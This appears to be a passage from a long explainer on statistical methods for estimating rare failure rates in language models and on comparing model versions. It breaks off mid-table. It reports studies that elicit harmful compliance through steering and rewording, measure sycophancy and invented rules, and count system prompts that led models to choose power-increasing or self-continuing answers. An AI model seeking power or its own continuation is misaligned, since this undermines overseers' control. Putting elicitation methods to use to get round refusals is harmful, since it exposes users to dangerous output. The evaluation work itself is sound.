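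For a rare failure, the shop can do much of the rechecking with little work by having people read every flagged answer. If they confirm 101 of 200 flags among 10,000 answers, the confirmed rate is 1.01%, and false alarms no longer affect the estimate. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives 1.1% again. If the sensitivity on the new model's answers is really 80%, the true rate is 1.3%, so the estimate is off by much less than it was with an outdated specificity. Finding the new sensitivity takes more work, because people have to look for failures among the 9,800 answers that the grader did not flag.

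## Failures too rare to count directly

Having people read every flagged answer works only if the sample contains some failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that a test of 10,000 answers will contain no examples of it, but it will occur about 10,000 times in a billion answers.

Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes more answers than the 300,000 that the rule of three requires for an upper bound. The standard error of a plain count, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(nR), where nR is the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, or 10 million answers. At one cent for each graded answer, the shop would pay $100,000 to measure one failure mode in one version of its assistant.

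Researchers have tried two ways to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer tests than direct counting needs. One is to make failures more common in the test than in real use, then correct the count for the difference. The other is to measure how close each input comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the inputs that come closest.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then reweighting the count to correct for this. Pinterest's system samples existing pictures this way. A tester can also sample a model's inputs this way before the model has answered any of them.

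As before, D(x) is the share of the deployment's traffic that input x makes up, and q(x) is its elicitation probability. Write G(x) for the share of x in the test, which the tester chooses. Statisticians call G the *proposal distribution*. If the test contains n inputs, and fᵢ is 1 when input xᵢ produces a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ · D(xᵢ) / G(xᵢ).

This gives the right answer on average because an input x turns up with probability G(x), the model fails on it with probability q(x), and each failure contributes D(x)/G(x). The product of the three is D(x) · q(x), and summing this over all inputs gives the failure rate R.

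Suppose one message in 1,000 to the shop asks for a refund on a gift-card purchase. The assistant invents a rule in 1% of its replies to those messages and practically never otherwise, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about ten of these requests and probably no failures. The shop instead uses a test of 10,000 messages in which half are gift-card refund requests, and finds 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the requests' share of real messages divided by their share of the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000. Random sampling would need 5 million messages for the same precision.

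The proposal must give every input that can cause the failure some chance of being drawn, or the count will miss those failures. The tester must also know how likely inputs are under D. If gift-card messages are really one in 500 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more test messages will not reveal the mistake.

### The five-nines study

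The gift-card example was easy because the shop already knew where its assistant failed. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to find failure-prone inputs automatically. Engineers use "five nines" to mean 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

They made fill-in-the-blank templates from nine word problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that current models answer almost perfectly. In one template, a juggler has a certain number of balls, some fraction of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. The blanks are the juggler's name, the place, the type of ball, the number of balls and the two fractions. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 questions per template, each with a known answer.

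The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every question several times, and a question counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong or tied with another.

The failures clustered on a few values of the blanks. On the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. There were 31 possible fractions, so an even spread would have put about 3% of the failures there. On a template about mixing drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the recipe's ratio had a 1 for cups of water, because Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On a template about harvests, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field's area was 35, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

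Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, a technique from the 1990s, to turn this clustering into a proposal distribution. It works as follows.

1. Start by giving every value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of questions, run the model and keep the questions it fails.
3. For each blank, calculate what share of the failures had each value. Weight each failure by D/G, so that a value does not look worse merely because the test has started to favour it.
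4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave them alone.
5. Repeat for ten rounds.
6. Mix in some of the original distribution, between 10% and 50%, so that no value disappears from the test.
7. Estimate the failure rate with the importance-sampling formula.

For the juggling template, the fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2%. If 82% of the failures in each batch have that value, its probability rises to about 11% after one update and 55% after ten. The sixth step mixes in 10% of the original distribution to limit the damage if the learned probabilities are poor. No weight can then be larger than ten, so the test needs at most about ten times as many questions as random sampling.

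The table shows some of the savings with 10% mixed in. A saving of 4 means random sampling needed four times as many questions to produce an equally narrow interval.

| Model | Template | Answers per question | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 |
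| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fish | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 |

The paper's headline saving of 156 is an outlier. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most answers per question, the median saving was 4.6. With four answers per question, savings ranged from none to about five. Savings grew with the number of answers because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which cluster more tightly. A shop assistant answers each customer once, so its failures include all the slips, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well there.

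The study also did not reach five nines (99.999% reliability). The lowest failure rate it estimated was 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. The cross-entropy method can't begin until a batch contains at least one failure, and a failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions would appear about once in the researchers' largest batches. They left out nine of the 27 model-template pairings because they had seen no failures in 100,000 questions.

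The estimates distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary test. With 16 answers per question, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate on the fish template, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

These rates apply when every combination of values in the questions is equally likely, which isn't true of any real deployment. To adapt the method, the shop could write templates for customers' messages, with blanks for the product, payment method and days since purchase, and take the frequency of each value from its logs. The resulting rate would cover only messages that fit the templates.

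### Rare answers to a single prompt

A single input can also produce a failure only once in many thousands of answers, so averaging over inputs is not enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated q(x) for one prompt at a time. They showed that a single answer to each prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

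To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per prompt, they made a second, less safe version of the model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to change its answers. They sampled answers from the steered version and weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. If the steered version writes a particular harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the original would write it once in a million, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. They used a form of the cross-entropy method to decide how strongly to steer, and mixed in the original model for the same reason that Kim and colleagues mixed in the original questions.

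This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. On small sets of leading questions, it also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, which are closer to the shop's problem. The reduction was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with counts from 10,000 answers and dropped the prompts for which the count was zero, so they tested the method only on probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 and above. Some of their published estimates are below one in a million, and those depend on the theory.

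A precise figure for one prompt is also a poor guide to how often a deployed model fails. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The shop would need q(x) for many phrasings, weighted by how often customers use each. The method also requires a grader that recognises the failure and access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model don't have.

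In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a steered version. They periodically shift sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal representations. This avoids the risk of a poor proposal distribution but still requires access to the model's internals.

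### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Developers often reduce a failure by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model a little further on selected examples. If this works, the failure becomes too rare to count easily. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the change made by fine-tuning until the failure is common, then use the results to calculate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

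A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Let p_before be the probability of a token before fine-tuning and p_after its probability afterwards. ALE samples each token with a probability proportional to

p_before × (p_before / p_after)^α.

At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 it is the original. Above zero, it amplifies whatever the fine-tuning suppressed. For example, if fine-tuning cut a token's probability by a factor of ten, from 0.1% to 0.01%, then setting α = 2 multiplies its original probability by 10² = 100, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

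The researchers' main example is a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that had been fine-tuned to compare secret passwords safely in computer code. The failure is an ordinary comparison whose running time can leak information about the secret. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. ALE then assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is a straight line in α:

log P(α) ≈ log P(4.5) + s · (α − 4.5).

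The slope s comes from the same 124 failures. The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer would become more likely as α rises, and s is the average over the failures. If s were 1.5, each step down would divide the failure rate by about 4.5, and the 5.5 steps to the fine-tuned model would reduce it from 12% to about 3 in 100,000.

ALE chooses where to measure by drawing samples at different values of α, without grading them, and calculating how far the model's output has moved from the original. The goal is a point where failures are common but their rate hasn't begun to level off near 100%.

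Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each of the simpler test cases required about 1,000 graded answers and 2,600 ungraded ones, whereas a direct count can require hundreds of thousands. All the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts, so they provide little evidence about longer answers or other models. The method requires the model's full token probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

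ALE developed from an earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse, measured how often several blends complied with harmful requests, and extended a straight line through the results to the original model. The 30× saving applies to distinguishing prompts that the model never complied with in 100,000 tries from those it complied with at least once, not to estimating a rate to a given precision. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical observation and may fail in other settings, and the same is true of ALE.

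### Working up to a severe failure in steps

Testers who can't see a model's token probabilities can still estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Suppose 10% of prompts produce answers of more than 1,000 words. The tester makes small random changes to those prompts and keeps the new versions whose answers still exceed 1,000 words. Of these, 10% produce answers of more than 2,000 words, and 20% of those produce answers of more than 4,000. The probability of an answer of more than 4,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, and the tester never has to measure an event rarer than one in ten at any stage.

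*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both long and repetitive answers from ten open models, with as few as 200 runs. The approach suits failures that come in degrees. An invented refund rule is either present or absent, so the shop would first need a way to measure how close an answer came to containing one.

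The inputs are a harder problem. Eshra and colleagues needed prompts they could change gradually, so they generated them from random numbers using another model's vocabulary. They warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment. The results changed substantially when the vocabulary came from a different model.

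### Extrapolating from the inputs closest to failure

The second strategy doesn't need any failures in the original test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the elicitation probability of each input in a sample, meaning the chance that the input produces the failure. An input with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually give a good answer when tried once, but it is far more likely to cause a failure than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. They examined how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of inputs, and used this to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

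They convert each elicitation probability q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

which rises with q but spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs with a score above ψ. For high scores, they assume that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. In a deployment of n inputs, the worst should be near the score that one input in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

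ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. Going from the worst of 100 messages to the worst of 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, each further factor of ten shrinks it by a quarter again, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 10,000 messages should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

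The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other maxima. One of its central theorems states that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of only three families of distribution, for a wide range of starting distributions. In one of the three, the Gumbel family, the probability of exceeding a high value x is

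1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β),

where μ and β set the location and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. The theorem doesn't say which family applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls during training, and then checked whether it fitted.

For the main test, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the scores instead of only the ten highest.

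They forecast three quantities. The table gives the average multiplicative error of each.

| Quantity | Fit to the top ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment's inputs | 47 | 235 |
| Share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per input | 19 | 330 |

An average error of a factor of 47 is large, even though the alternative was worse. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by well over a factor of 100 on average. Fitting to 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the error in most cases, to a factor of 16 to 29. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

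Calculating q by drawing many answers takes a lot of compute, so in most of these tests the researchers used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword, which requires only a single pass through the model. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted how many contained useful information. The average error was about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the sample would remain the worst. But this test had at most 10,000 deployment queries, and the probabilities were higher.

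The researchers also tried 100,000 system prompts for ordinary applications to see which led a model to choose answers that increased its own power or kept it running. Forecasts of the share of prompts that did so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal forecasts.

Angell and colleagues combined the two strategies by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities. They split the reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but they required little extrapolation because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

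### When the sample lacks a kind of input

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and they say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Even a representative sample can miss rare prompts that will appear in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts will probably not include it, but a deployment of ten billion will include it about 100 times. If such prompts are much riskier than the others, the forecast will be too low because the line was fitted without them.

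Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast fitted to 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment of 2,050 prompts. They picked this example because the error was large. Still, the forecasts underestimated the risk for all eleven models, which is strong evidence that Jones and colleagues' results, in which only a third of forecasts were too low, do not carry over to every set of real prompts.

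Importance sampling has the same weakness, because its weights depend on D. If the shop opens in a new country and starts receiving questions about customs duties, a reweighted test of last year's messages will still estimate last year's failure rate.

### When the proposal misses some of the failures

A poor proposal is harder to notice than a missing kind of input, because the result can look precise. Suppose the shop runs its gift-card test, but the assistant also fails on 1 in 10,000 of all other messages. The true rate is then about 11 in 100,000. There is a 61% chance that the assistant fails on none of the 5,000 other messages in the test, in which case the shop will report 1 in 100,000, about one-eleventh of the true rate, with a narrow interval. If it fails on one of them, that failure has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a gift-card failure, and the estimate rises to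 about 21 in 100,000. The estimator is correct on average only because a few results that are much too high offset many that are too low.

The same thing happened in Reichherzer and colleagues' experiments. Besides the straight-line estimate, they calculated an importance-sampling estimate from each batch of amplified answers. Both estimates worked well for the short pieces of code, where each failure had a single form. For longer functions, the amplified model sometimes wrote faulty code of a different kind from the target model's. The table shows each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect. *Coverage* is the share of the target model's failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

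| Failure rate by direct count | Coverage | Straight line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 110 in 100,000 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods when coverage was high, but it missed by a factor of up to about 80 when coverage was low. The straight line's worst errors were smaller but still serious. A tester can't tell whether coverage is high or low, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is still a warning that at least one of them is inaccurate.

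For even rarer events, a search for failing inputs may find nothing. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that a random input would make a small model produce a particular token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A method that recombines the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on which error is worse. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer an overestimate, while a team with few engineers may not want to chase false alarms. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for developing methods that do not have to find a failing input, which could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour.

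### When the tail has a different shape

Extrapolation can also fail when the sample is representative, because the scores may not follow a straight line as far out as the deployment reaches. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the forecast's error to noise from fitting a line to a handful of scores, and part to curvature. With the usual way of estimating how rare each score is, the noise tends to make forecasts too high. Curvature makes the forecast too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare more quickly. Ten scores from a sample of 1,000 give little indication of which way the curve will bend at a million.

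Pernice and Aranguri point out that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the collection of prompts more than the model. Schwarzer and Niekum call the shape of the tail a property of the model, but they are referring to a fixed set of inputs. The two views are compatible because the scores depend on both the model and the prompts. A line fitted to machine-written queries therefore may not hold for customers' messages, even with the same model.

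### Reusing the results on a later version

Testing would take much less work if a developer could learn once where a model fails and use that knowledge for every later version. None of these experiments on sampling distributions and fitted tails tested whether this is possible. Kim and colleagues learned a separate distribution for each model and template, Angell and colleagues chose a separate steered version for each model, and Jones and colleagues fitted each line to the scores of the model they were forecasting. ALE estimates the failure rates of an earlier and a later version from one batch, but it needs the token probabilities of both, so it can't forecast the rate of a version that doesn't exist yet.

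An old proposal distribution over inputs still gives an estimate that is right on average for a new model, provided it includes every input that can cause a failure, because the weights D/G do not depend on the model. The estimate may be less precise, however. After the cross-entropy method has concentrated on 2/7, a new version might fail on 5/7 instead. With 10% of the original distribution mixed in, 5/7 could appear only a tenth as often as in a random sample, and the test would be worse than plain counting. The models in the study already differ in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had no failures in 100,000 juggling questions when it answered each one eight times, so a test concentrated on gpt-oss-20b's weak spot would have been wasted on it. Mixing in 50% of the original distribution would limit the loss to a factor of about two, but the savings would be smaller when the old weak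 spots remain.

A fitted tail has no such protection, because its slope and intercept come from the old model's scores. Schwarzer and Niekum showed how easily these can change. They fine-tuned models to straighten their tails and make forecasts more accurate. In the example where the forecast had been about 60 times too low, training the model for 200 steps, while changing it as little as possible, brought the forecast within a factor of two. They fitted a new line after the training, and a developer who updates a model for any other reason would have to do the same, using elicitation probabilities from the new version.

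## The same test on successive versions of a model

A developer who wants a failure rate for a new version of a model usually repeats the test used on the old one. The best-known comparison of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then ran ChatGPT, on the same questions. OpenAI offered these versions as fixed snapshots, so the researchers knew which ones they were comparing.

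| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers, which the models should not give | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| 50 easy programming problems | Code that passed the tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

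On 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points.

The share of working code fell because the June versions put formatting marks around their code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the marks stop the code from running. When Chen and colleagues later removed the marks and tested the code again, GPT-4's March version failed 48% of the problems and its June version 30%. A programmer who copied out the code by hand would have seen that improvement, while a company whose software ran the code directly would have seen GPT-4's failure rate rise from 48% to 90%.

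The result on primes drew the most attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* calls it "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". The article also quotes OpenAI employees, who wrote that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### A test made only of primes

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%.

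*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) added the composite numbers that the earlier test lacked. It tested the same versions on 500 of them from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In most of the transcripts, the model listed the possible divisors without trying them, so Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful" at the task. They thought GPT-4 had lost no ability and only its default answer had changed.

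Matei Zaharia confirmed to them that the team was not accusing OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. If its results on the primes stayed the same, it recognised about 70% of the new composites in March and nearly all of them in June. Those two figures give its accuracy for any mix of numbers:

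| Share of primes in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (revised version) | 84% | 51% |
| 11% (numbers picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000) | 73% | 89% |

The same pair of models shows a fall of 95 percentage points, a fall of 33 or a rise of 16, depending only on how many primes the tester includes.

The revised result confirms that the June version answered "not prime" to almost everything. The two teams' results differ for the March version, probably because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the easy ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' set included numbers like 4,323, which is a multiple of 3. GPT-4 divided it by 3 and got 1,441, but wrongly recorded a remainder and called the number prime. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end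 in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on an equal mix of primes and randomly chosen composites. GPT-4 also scored about 84% in March, so its score is weak evidence that it could test for primes.

Another test in the revised paper is better evidence that something useful had changed. A number is *happy* if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers there were in a short interval. When they told it to think step by step, it was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that there was one happy number. Without that instruction, it scored 27% in March and 32% in June. The instruction therefore raised the March version's score by 57 percentage points and the June version's by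 only three. The June version had largely stopped showing its working. On the questions about primes, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters in March to four in June.

Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Part of their evidence again depends on a strict definition of compliance. They asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, and the share of replies that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, mainly because the June version capitalised the word.

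In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. That may be right, but a failure rate measures how often a model fails with the prompt it gets. A company whose prompt relied on "think step by step" had a less accurate product in June, even if a better prompt existed.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

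The online shop can avoid the problem with the primes by drawing its test messages at random from real traffic. It then gives every message to both versions, with the same system prompt and tools, and judges the replies by the same written definition of failure. Suppose it does this with 2,000 messages.

| | New version fails | New version succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 12 |
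| **Old version succeeds** | 32 | 1,948 |

The old version fails on 20 messages (1%) and the new one on 40 (2%). To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the shop can use a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The 1,956 messages on which the versions agree do not help to show which version fails more, so the test ignores them. On the other 44, only one version failed. If the two failure rates were equal, each of these would be as likely to count against the old version as the new one, like 44 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

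z = (32 − 12) / √(32 + 12) = 20 / 6.63 ≈ 3.0.

A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about 0.4% of the time, so the new version very probably fails more often on messages like these. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.35 to 1.65 percentage points.

Testing each version on its own random sample of 2,000 messages would have given a z of about 2.6 for the same two rates. Using the same messages for both versions helps more when the versions fail on more of the same messages. If the new version had also failed on 18 of the 20 messages that the old version failed on, z would have been 20/√24, or about 4.1.

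For very small counts, the shop should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If no messages fail only on the old version, at least six must fail only on the new one to reach the usual 5% threshold. The shop should also allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it checks 20 failure modes and nothing has changed, it should expect about one to cross that threshold by chance. Messages from the same conversation are not independent tosses, so the shop should take only one message from each conversation.

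### Equal totals and different failures

If 20 messages fail only on the old version and 20 others fail only on the new one, both failure rates are 1% and z is zero, even though the versions have no failures in common. A shop that sends gift-card refunds to a human because the old version handled them badly would now be checking the wrong kind of message.

In the 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed.

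Some of these changes would have occurred without an update, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 40 of the shop's messages each have a 50% chance of causing a failure, and the rest never cause one. If one version is run twice, about 20 messages fail each time. On average, ten fail in both runs, ten only in the first and ten only in the second. A tester who thought the runs came from different versions would report about ten problems fixed and ten new ones.

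Running the old version twice shows how much its answers vary without an update. Chen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. GPT-3.5's answer changed on 27% of the questions between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8%, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so the update caused most of the change.

This kind of comparison needs the old version's answer to each message, not just its total score, so the shop should save those answers while it can still run that version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits its own earlier experiment, which ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the 15 models the experiment had named were no longer available. The researchers could repeat much of their analysis only because they had kept 293 raw outputs.

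### Three generations of four open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, looked at whether an organisation can carry a test score over from one generation of a model to the next. They tested three successive generations from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered 200 questions from each of five tests, covering truthfulness, social bias and safety, with three wordings of the prompt. Four families, five tests and two steps between generations give 40 changes in score.

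Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. Chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. A few large swings raise the average, and the median change was 5.7 points. Nineteen of the 40 changes (47.5%) were declines, though six of those were smaller than 2.2 points and may be noise. Counting gains and losses together, scores rose by about 2.3 points per generation, so the models improved slightly overall but often got worse on a particular test.

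Fan and colleagues also report that truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation. This fall came entirely from the step between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where the score dropped from 51.3% to 24.7%. The other seven steps averaged a small gain. Qwen's score on one of the bias tests rose by 24 points and then fell by 22, which suggests that the model's handling of multiple-choice questions may have changed along with its biases.

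The models had at most 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and four of the five tests were non-standard versions. Three of the eight steps between generations also changed the model's size. Fan and colleagues kept only total scores, so nobody can apply McNemar's test to their results or find out how many individual answers changed. Still, they sensibly advise users to treat a score as applying only to the version tested and to measure again when a new generation comes out. The production rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which also rose in some cases and fell in others, support the same advice for much larger models.

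### Harmful answers from eight multimodal models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 prompts to four commercial models that accept images as well as text, and later gave the same prompts to the models' successors. Twenty-six specialists wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers, half with text alone and half with an image. People who did not know which model had written an answer rated how harmful it was, producing 82,256 ratings. The table shows the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

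| Earlier model | Text only | With image | Later model | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 6.7% | GPT-5 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | under 3% | under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63% | 72% | Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 36% | Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 35.4% |

These rates do not match the paper's summary of the changes. Ford and colleagues report an overall change of +8% for the GPT models, with a 4% fall for text and an 18% rise for images, but the rates in the table rise by more than 20 percentage points for both. They also describe Qwen as slightly improved, although its rates hardly changed. Both the rates and the summary show harmful answers becoming more common in the GPT and Claude models and less common in Pixtral, but the size of each change is uncertain.

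Seventeen people rated answers from the earlier models, and 12 rated answers from the later ones. If the second group was stricter, every later model would have looked worse. That could explain part of the rise, but not why Pixtral's rate fell.

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer prompts. A refusal counts as harmless, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores well whatever its other answers are like. If a model refuses 90% of such prompts and gives a harmful answer to a fifth of the rest, its rate of harmful answers is 2%. If the next version refuses only 60% and still gives a harmful answer to a fifth of the rest, its rate is 8%. For this reason, Ford and colleagues recommend measuring refusals separately.

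### How long reported weaknesses last

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou extended the idea beyond pairs of versions. (James Zou had also worked on the 2023 comparison.) They chose 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects such as counting letters, inventing citations and flattering the user, and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

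For each finding, they divided the size of the effect in the newer models by its size in the original paper. A result of 1 means the effect is unchanged, and 0 means it has disappeared. They fitted a trend to these results against the models' release dates and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
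|---|---|---|
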